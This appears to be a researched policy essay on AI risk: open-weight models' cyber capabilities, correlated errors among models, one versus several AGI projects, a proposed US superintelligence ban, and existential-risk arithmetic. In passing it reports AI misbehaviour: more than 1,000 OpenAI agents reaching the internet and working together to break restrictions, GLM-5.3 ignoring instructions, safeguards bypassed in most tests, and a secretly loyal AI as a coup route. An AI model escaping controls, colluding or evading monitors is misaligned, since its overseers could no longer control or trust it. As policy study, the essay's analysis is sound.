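AISI tested leading open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On AISI's 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

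Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates GLM-5.3's lag from different tests, so the slightly longer figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened.

At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. This gives a defender with access to the closed model a useful but hardly overwhelming advantage.

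Open models can also be much cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, had similar results to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model for the same money.

A small gap makes it harder for any one company to dominate, as OpenAI's founders hoped. It also shortens the defenders' head start.

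### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights at first, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB and calls that hurdle brutal. Few people could run the model at home, but a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent suitable machines.

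The release came about 20 weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing. At the average rate of 21 patches a week, open-source maintainers could have fixed about 430 flaws in that time, less than a tenth of those Anthropic had reported by November.

Figures from Z.ai, which KIberblick and Baptista and Chen report, compare GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5:

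| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It came closer to the older Mythos Preview, building working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

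Anthropic's researchers were more worried about GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to criticise the release. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai itself reported a large improvement.

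Z.ai argues that defenders need "an open shield" of open models because attackers can already study so much open software. It offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports the argument that open models help defenders, at least those who know how to use them.

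Some evidence suggested that the alarm was exaggerated. In July, US and UK government testers examined Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. But CAISI gave Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32%, and a few weeks later Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reassuring test of one open model can quickly go out of date.

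Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described the wave as the moment when cyber risks from AI began to materialise. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like the system working, since more people were trying to repair the internet.

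Defenders with closed models also find and disclose flaws, so Black October is not evidence that open weights caused the trouble. The lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 also proves little. Attackers who run a private copy leave no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model they used.

### What governments can still control

In July, before GLM-5.3 appeared, Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. US officials considered action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging them not to restrict the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

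Amodei nevertheless opposed a blanket ban. In the post for Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Such a ban would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate an attack.

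Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle such questions before each release.

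Anthropic would benefit commercially from the chip restrictions, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But mandatory tests would apply to its own models too, and such tests address the risk more directly than a rule about a model's country of origin.

Export controls such as the June order to Anthropic can affect what a company sells or hosts, but not model weights that people around the world have already copied. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

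Chips are a promising point of control because, unlike model weights, they can't be downloaded. Restricting them could delay the next dangerous model and limit how many copies of the current one an attacker can run. It would not recall copies already downloaded, and Amodei accepts that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Howard was more sceptical, arguing that people could train a model together on the graphics chips in their home computers, but admitted that organising this on a large scale would be difficult.

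### How often models make the same mistake

The case for many AIs assumes that some will catch what others miss. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested a related assumption, that models from different companies make different mistakes. They used three sets of data:

- answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public ranking of models run by Stanford University
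- answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a ranking run by Hugging Face
- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs.

Two good models will give the same correct answers, so that agreement doesn't show whether they share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

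Suppose someone asks two models the same question and investigates only if their answers differ. If the models' errors were random, this check would miss a third of the questions that both got wrong. At the average rate of agreement on wrong answers in Helm, it would miss 60%.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. When two closely related models from Meta, one of which added the ability to process images, both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from another company, Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

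More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points. If this pattern has continued, the best models of 2026 may be more alike than those in the study.

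A hiring simulation shows how this can weaken a group of supposedly separate judges. Each firm used an AI to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked them independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used a mixture of models, around 20% received none, about what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of this agreement was probably justified, since some résumés were unsuitable.

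These results are a reason for concern about AI defenders, but they don't measure how well AI defends against attacks. Some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so models may agree on them without sharing a deep flaw. Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas a defender needs to know how often both would miss the same attack.

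### Why a thousand copies count as nearly one

If different models can be this similar, copies of the same model are even less independent. Suppose a model misses 10% of attacks of a certain kind, 9% because of a blind spot in its weights and 1% by chance, which varies from copy to copy. Every copy has the same blind spot, so a thousand copies would all miss about 9% of these attacks. Two independent models with the same 10% failure rate would both miss only 1%.

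Changing a model's instructions may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which different prompts and more randomness did not fix the lack of variety in a model's code. Judging by the two Meta models, adapting a shared base model may also leave most of its errors in place. A country with thousands of customised versions of one open model could therefore be much less protected than it appears.

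Open weights can make a shared blind spot easier to exploit. An attacker can download the model that many companies use to check software and keep altering a piece of malicious code until the model fails to detect it. The model's developer can't see these attempts. Code that gets past the attacker's copy will probably get past most of the other copies too.

Copies of one open-weight model add little more than one independent judgement to the defence. But a thousand copies can scan far more software than one, and if a flood destroys one owner's computers, the rest can continue working. The copies also have a thousand owners, each with their own intentions, so publishing the model can add a thousand possible attackers.

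A misaligned open model would be a more serious case. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This is not evidence that it would try to take control of anything. But if a much more capable model had a dangerous hidden goal, other copies of it would be poor safeguards because they would probably share that goal.

### When spreading AI makes people safer

Wide access to AI models helps most when defence is cheap and fast. Suppose ten attackers have a capable model and each has a 20% chance of success, so two succeed on average. If publishing the weights adds another 90 attackers, the number of successful attacks falls only if better defences push each attacker's chance below 2%. This might happen with software if defenders use the model to repair common flaws quickly. It is much less likely with engineered viruses, because an attacker might need only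 weeks while defenders need years.

For many AIs to restrain a dangerous one, it also must not be far ahead of them. The gap in cyber ability is probably small enough now, but it might grow. Howard points out that companies with full access to the best models can use them to build better ones, which could increase their lead. Open models six months behind would then offer little protection against a company or an AI that improved enormously in those six months.

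Variety matters too, but it can mean giving up accuracy. In the hiring simulation, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar judgements than a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up for it. A hospital choosing a second AI to check the first should look for a good model that fails in different ways, which it can learn only by testing the two together. Kim and colleagues recommend that the organisations behind public rankings routinely track correlations between models' errors, since they already have the data.

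A developer can meet some of these conditions before publishing. It could let defenders use a closed version first, then release the weights once the most important repairs are complete. Z.ai waited only two weeks. For a model that could help make a pandemic weapon, even a delay of several years might be too short, because people cannot patch their immune systems as they patch software.

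## One AI project, several, or none

A company that restricts or publishes a model decides who may use something it has already built. Governments could step in earlier and limit how many organisations build the most powerful AI. Some people want the United States and its allies to develop human-level AI, or AGI, in a single project. Others want nobody to build AI that surpasses people.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares having one project with having several. A government could create a single project by merging the existing ones or by shutting down all but the leader. The paper considers the effects on racing, the concentration of power and security against theft. Forethought finds the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that one project would be worse than several.

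### Racing at home and with China

Developers competing to reach AGI first may neglect safety to save time. A single project would have no Western competitor, which should reduce this pressure. Forethought suspects the benefit might be modest, because teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

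The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. It depends mainly on the size of the US lead, because a country that is far ahead has time to stop and check its work. Pooling all the US companies' computing power could increase that lead, so moving faster at first might let the United States move more slowly later. Forethought thinks a pause would be especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival.

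But China might respond by merging its own projects. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and gains six more by merging its AI projects. If China then gains eight months by doing the same, the US lead shrinks to ten months. A single US project might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas, and China might take drastic steps to slow it down, such as blockading Taiwan. Even if the lead grew, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to pause just before the finish.

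### Power in fewer hands

A single project would have far more resources than any of several competing ones, and no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Companies that compete for customers have to offer good products at reasonable prices, but a single project would have less reason to sell its best models and could keep them for itself. Forethought expects AI to become powerful enough that people without access to it would have much less influence over their own lives.

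The project would probably also work more closely with the US government. Forethought points out that the president could give one project more attention than each of five. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

The worst result would be a coup that led to a permanent dictatorship. Somebody inside the project could train its AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the public but obeyed one person. With several projects, experts elsewhere might discover this, and the plotters would face opponents with similar AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but a dictator whose AI did their work might never lose power.

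### A richer prize for thieves

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and better access to government protection, so Forethought thinks the model weights would be harder to steal. But the weights would also be worth more, so they might attract more serious attacks, perhaps before the defences were ready. A very large project could also have more weak points than several small ones, since some risks grow with the number of employees and buildings.

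Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance per year of losing their weights to a thief. The chance that at least one does is 27%. Now suppose they merge into one project, where each serious attempt at theft has a 2% chance of success. The yearly risk is then below 27% only if thieves make 15 or fewer attempts a year. Whether a merger helps therefore depends on how many more attempts it provokes, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

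Better security would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive for a sustained effort. A merger could therefore reduce proliferation without protecting the US lead. Forethought also argues that the government could provide strong security for several projects, or require it. This is plausible, but every project would have to meet the standard, because a thief needs only one copy and can target the project with the weakest defences.

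### Why the best guess is against a merger

Forethought is unsure how a merger would affect theft and the race with China, but fairly confident that it would concentrate power. It also thinks regulation could prevent much of the harm from racing between Western companies. It doubts that the benefits of one project would be large, so the danger of dictatorship is enough for it to oppose a merger.

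This conclusion could easily change if good regulation proved impossible or China lacked the chips to keep up. It depends even more on the relative size of the risks. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for even a modest improvement in safety.

Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway because training costs keep rising. Forethought replies that rising costs point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose training a leading model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies sharing the market equally would each take in $125 billion and profit, while three would each take in about $83 billion and lose money.

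Forethought also thinks the quality of the rules matters more than the number of projects. Three well-regulated companies might be safer than a monopoly that answers to nobody, but less safe than a well-run monopoly if regulation were weak. Both arrangements need a competent US government to work well, so a government that could not regulate several companies might not be able to manage a single project either.

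### The case for one holder

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends the opposite view. It considers a future in which artificial superintelligence (ASI) can invent weapons and build even stronger AI. If many people had ASI, the most vicious of them might attack first, and everyone else would need a defence against every new weapon. Fewer holders would mean fewer chances for a reckless one to cause a disaster or build a misaligned AI by mistake. A single holder with a secure lead could also take more time over safety.

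The essay also makes a more unusual argument, that secure power would improve the person who held it. Its author believes that most people care at least a little about others, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because of fear, greed and false information. A king who lost power might be killed along with his family. Soviet officials lied about what they could produce. One regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years.

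A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need to take anyone's wealth. The ruler would also have an adviser that could tell the truth, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. The author expects most people in that position to become kinder and wiser over decades or centuries, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%. A small cooperative group would be safer than one person because its members could outvote a cruel member.

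This is a serious argument, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has ever had such secure power, so history can't test the prediction directly. The author's knowledge of Russian serfdom, one of the main historical examples, came entirely from asking AI models. A critic who replied to the essay argues that people who hurt others for a small profit are not good people with bad incentives, and that they might still hurt others for pleasure when they no longer needed the money.

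The author accepts that a ruler could order the AI to flatter, and that competition for power favours bad people. The remaining 1–10% risk is also very large when everyone's entire future is at stake. Partly for that reason, the author would prefer to slow or pause AI development, and supports concentrated power only as the least bad option if development continues.

### The One Ring

People who fear a single AI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring could give its owner power over the world, but it corrupted even those who wanted to do good with it. The comparison is about the owner's situation, since AI has no evil will like the Ring's. People behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, punish them or refuse to help. A project that needed nobody would be free of these pressures, and would probably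 attract people who wanted that freedom.

Both sides agree that the holder would no longer need anyone. Optimists expect this to remove the fear that makes rulers cruel, while pessimists expect rulers to behave worse once they don't depend on others. Either could be right about a particular person. The pessimistic argument should carry more weight in deciding whether to create such a position, because nobody could remove a bad holder afterwards.

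There is also a moral objection that even under a kind ruler, everyone else would live at that ruler's mercy, much as an enslaved person with a gentle master is still not free. A project run by many countries would be less objectionable if their citizens agreed to it and could oversee it. But getting that agreement takes time, and there might not be enough if AI went from human-level to superhuman within months.

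The One Ring argument gives a reason to distrust anyone who wants to run a single AI project and sees no serious moral downside to it. It does not prove that a single project is always the wrong choice, because several competing projects might be worse at agreeing on safety standards.

### One trainer, many sellers

Forethought describes a compromise in which a single project trains the most capable models and tests their safety, but does little else. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The public would get useful AI at competitive prices, while the riskiest work happened in one place. The rules could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

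These rules would be "easier to go back on" than real competition. A company with rivals sells good products because it would lose money if it stopped, whereas a monopoly would sell them only because a rule required it. Once the monopoly had enormous power, it might ignore the rule or persuade the government to change it. Forethought has not seen a plan that seems close to strong enough to prevent this.

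The sellers would not provide much redundancy either. Twenty companies might offer different versions of the model, but all of them would depend on one supplier. If that supplier cut them off, they would all lose access to new models at once. Their versions would also share any hidden flaw in the original.

Another option is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable AI. To stop the leading project from getting too far ahead, the government could also make it sell its rivals the weights of older models. Forethought suggests models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for the leader's best model. These rules could be revoked too, but the other projects would still exist, with their own staff, computers and models, and a strong interest in objecting.

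### Redundancy among institutions

Several AI projects can protect society from one another, as separate courts, parliaments and newspapers protect it from a would-be dictator. If one project's leaders try to seize power, the others may be able to expose or resist them. This redundancy differs from keeping spare copies of a seed collection because the other projects have to act against the one that fails.

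Having several AI projects provides protection only if the other projects are willing to act and have not fallen too far behind the leader. A few companies could also agree to share power among themselves, in which case three projects would provide little more protection than one.

Each project is also another chance to build a misaligned AI. If each has an independent 5% chance of building one that escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe, the risk is 5% with one project and about 14% with three. Adding two projects would have to reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship by at least nine percentage points to be worthwhile, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad and nothing else changes.

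The real increase might be smaller because companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so their AIs could share the same flaws. The projects would then be poor checks on each other's AIs. They could still be useful checks on each other's leaders, because training AIs in similar ways would not make the leaders tyrants.

Competition could also raise each project's 5% risk. If racing made every project more careless and doubled its risk to 10%, three independent projects would have a 27% chance of at least one catastrophe. A central body that only slowed dangerous training could reduce that chance without putting all the projects under one leader.

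### Building none

With no holders, the containment formula gives a risk of zero. In the United States, this idea has reached Congress as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced later that month. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, from Sanders's office, their reasons included an incident that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at the company got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break its restrictions.

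*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Its definition of superintelligence includes any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

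Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans might support it.

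### Is the danger at the frontier?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, also treats recursive self-improvement as the main danger. danielms argues that present open-weight models are neither intelligent enough to improve themselves nor able to work alone for long enough. Smaller developers could not use them for this anyway, because AI research takes a huge amount of computing power. The leading companies have both the computers and much stronger unreleased models, so danielms wants governments to stop frontier development without necessarily banning open weights.

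Some evidence suggests that self-improvement has begun in a limited form. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People still direct that research, so this is a long way from an AI improving itself without limit, but it suggests looking for the danger at the leading companies.

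danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, which would benefit if regulators concentrated on its competitors. The argument is also about only one danger. An open model that can't improve itself may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. And a model that is safely behind the frontier today may not stay behind if the frontier stops moving. At AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months in cyber ability, open models could catch up within a year, and the ban would then have to cover their developers too.

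### What a ban would cost, and who would enforce it

The bill may forbid more than its summary suggests. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), it lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and bans any system that has even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing AI. The bill would also ban possessing such a system, which would probably deprive the partners in Project Glasswing of their model.

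The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban would sacrifice medical discoveries, scientific progress and lower prices because of dangers that are still speculative. These losses are real, but they have to be weighed against the size of the danger. If a ten-year pause delayed medicines that would have saved a million lives a year, ten million people would die who could have been saved. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one-eighth of a percentage point.

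A permanent ban is harder to justify in this way. The losses it causes grow every year, while the danger it prevents might shrink as researchers learn to control AI.

ITIF also argues that China would continue, so the ban would give up the US lead without eliminating the risk. In terms of the formula, the number of projects would fall but not to zero, and the remaining ones might be less careful. To address this, the bill would seek agreements with other countries. If they refused, a US pause would last only until a rival caught up, and Americans would have little influence over what the rival built.

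Even a worldwide ban would be difficult to enforce. Frontier AI still needs large data centres, which are much easier to find than a forgotten vial of smallpox. But if better methods reduced the computing power required, inspectors would have to watch many smaller sites. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* predicts that preventing people from building dangerous AI would eventually require very detailed surveillance of computers and factories. Whoever ran that surveillance would have great power over everyone else, so a strict ban could bring back the danger of tyranny even if nobody built a superintelligence.

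The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He also thinks the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure AI abilities, and that authoritarians could exploit this uncertainty by manipulating the rules. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre that would allow less capable AI and specialised tools to continue. Developers could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them.

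A rule that let companies proceed only after meeting a safety standard would give them a reason to work on safety. It would still require tests that a model could not pass through deception. If no developer could meet the standard, the rule would work as a ban, but the authority could lift it without a new law from Congress.

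## A worked comparison with numbers

A settlement on Mars and a limit on who may use powerful AI protect against largely different dangers. One way to compare them is to estimate how many percentage points each would take off the chance of existential catastrophe over the same century.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so the probability of extinction is

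p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, but subtracting the same number of percentage points from different factors has different effects. In this example, taking five points off e lowers p to 0.5%, taking five off c lowers it to 0.75%, and taking five off g lowers it to 0.9%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with the resources they have.

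A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100% and there is little point in spending money to lower it. Deflecting asteroids (which lowers c) and securing food supplies (which lowers e) are better investments.

Containment is mainly a form of prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many kinds of attack by malicious groups. Containment can also help with response, since a company that keeps control of its model can switch it off. Redundancy, including shelters and settlements on other planets, mostly adds resilience.

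The paper classifies a hostile AI as an "agency risk", in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an attacker can anticipate the survivors' plans, so e is probably close to 100%. Staffed underground refuges might lower it a little, but prevention looks more promising.

The model covers only extinction. A permanent tyranny could leave billions of people alive, so any comparison of existential risks has to account for it separately.

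### An illustrative century

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and all other threats together have a 4% chance. A self-sufficient settlement already exists. It saves humanity's future in half of the other catastrophes but in only 2% of those caused by AI, because an AI could follow people there. The settlement removes

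0.5 × 4 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.2 percentage points

Now suppose governments restrict access to powerful AI instead. Let r be the share of AI risk that this prevents, and let t be the percentage points of permanent tyranny that it adds by concentrating power. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the restriction removes

10r − t percentage points

The restriction does better than the settlement if r is above 22%, assuming it adds no risk of tyranny. If it adds one percentage point to that risk, r must be above 32%. The restriction does not have to work very well to do better than the settlement, because it acts on the larger risk.

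(Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, since humanity can be destroyed only once. If the risks are independent, the total is 13.6%, not 14%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The same calculation works for other inputs. Let A be the risk from AI and B the risk from everything else, both in percentage points. If a settlement saves a share a of the AI cases and b of the others, the break-even value of r is

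a + (bB + t) / A

Restriction is much less attractive when A is small. If the risk from AI is only 1%, the settlement removes 2.02 percentage points of risk, while even a perfect restriction with no danger of tyranny removes just one. A perfect restriction reduces risk more than the settlement only if A is above about 2%. For a restriction that prevents half of AI catastrophes, the threshold is 4.2%, or 6.3% if it adds one percentage point of risk from tyranny.

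### If the settlement comes late

The calculation so far assumes that the settlement already exists. Suppose instead that it takes 30 years to become independent, and that threats other than AI are spread evenly over the century. The settlement then comes too late for 30% of those threats. If all the danger from AI also falls within those 30 years, the settlement doesn't reduce it, and the total risk falls by only 1.4 percentage points. The break-even value of r drops to 14% with no added risk of tyranny, and to 24% with one percentage point of added risk.

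The timing of the AI danger matters little to this result. If half of the danger came after the settlement was ready, the settlement would remove only 1.5 points instead of 1.4, because it saves so few people from AI even when it is ready in time. Most of the loss from the settlement being late comes from missing 30 years of pandemics, wars and other threats. If the risk from AI is only 1%, even the late settlement beats a perfect restriction.

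### Ord's table

Toby Ord published the best-known list of existential risk estimates by cause in *The Precipice* (2020). Aird (2020) collected most of these estimates in a database, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the rest.

| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made threats | 1 in 30 |
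| Other human-made threats, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All threats | 1 in 6 |

The 10% for AI in the example matches Ord's figure. The 4% for everything else is close to 3.7%, the table's total for specific threats other than AI, which leaves out the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. Engineered pandemics make up about nine-tenths of that 3.7%. The case for a settlement therefore rests largely on whether it would survive a pandemic that killed everyone else. A staffed refuge on Earth might also survive, and people could build it much sooner.

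Including the two vaguer categories raises the total for the other threats to about 9%. If a settlement saved humanity in half of those cases, the break-even r would rise to 47%. But nobody can know whether a settlement would survive unforeseen threats, and it might not escape a dystopia.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Changing only the AI estimate by that much moves the break-even r from 22% to as little as 9% or as much as 62%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even this range is wide enough. The post also points out that Ord does not say exactly which AI catastrophes his 1 in 10 estimate covers. It might include only AI systems seizing control, or also people misusing them.

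In his later talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen. Neither change affects the comparison much. Tripling the estimate for nuclear war would add only 0.1 percentage points to the amount of risk the settlement removes.

### Newer estimates

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts in May and June about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of one by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Shane Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 is closer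 to the rapid scenario, although Minimal AGI would match only typical people. The 10% figure therefore probably deserves more weight.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%.

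In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 people gave a median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents were attending a meeting about existential risk, and people who think the risk is small rarely choose to work on it. The question covered all causes, though the survey was mainly about AI.

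The table keeps the other threats at 4% and assumes that the settlement already exists.

| Estimate | Risk used for AI | Break-even r, no added tyranny | Break-even r, one point of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | Settlement always wins | Settlement always wins |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 2% | Settlement always wins, but only just | Settlement always wins |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 10% | 22% | 32% |
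| Concerned experts | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | 10% | 14% |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 10% of people, so the chance of an existential catastrophe might be lower than the experts' figures. It might also be higher, because an AI could permanently take control without killing that many.

The highest estimate of AI risk in the table is about 200 times the lowest, which is enough to reverse the answer. The risk from AI is therefore the most important input, but its size relative to the other threats matters more than its absolute size. If every risk in the original example were ten times smaller, with 1% from AI and 0.4% from everything else, the break-even r with no added tyranny would still be 22%. A perfect restriction beats the settlement whenever AI accounts for more than about a third of the total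 risk.

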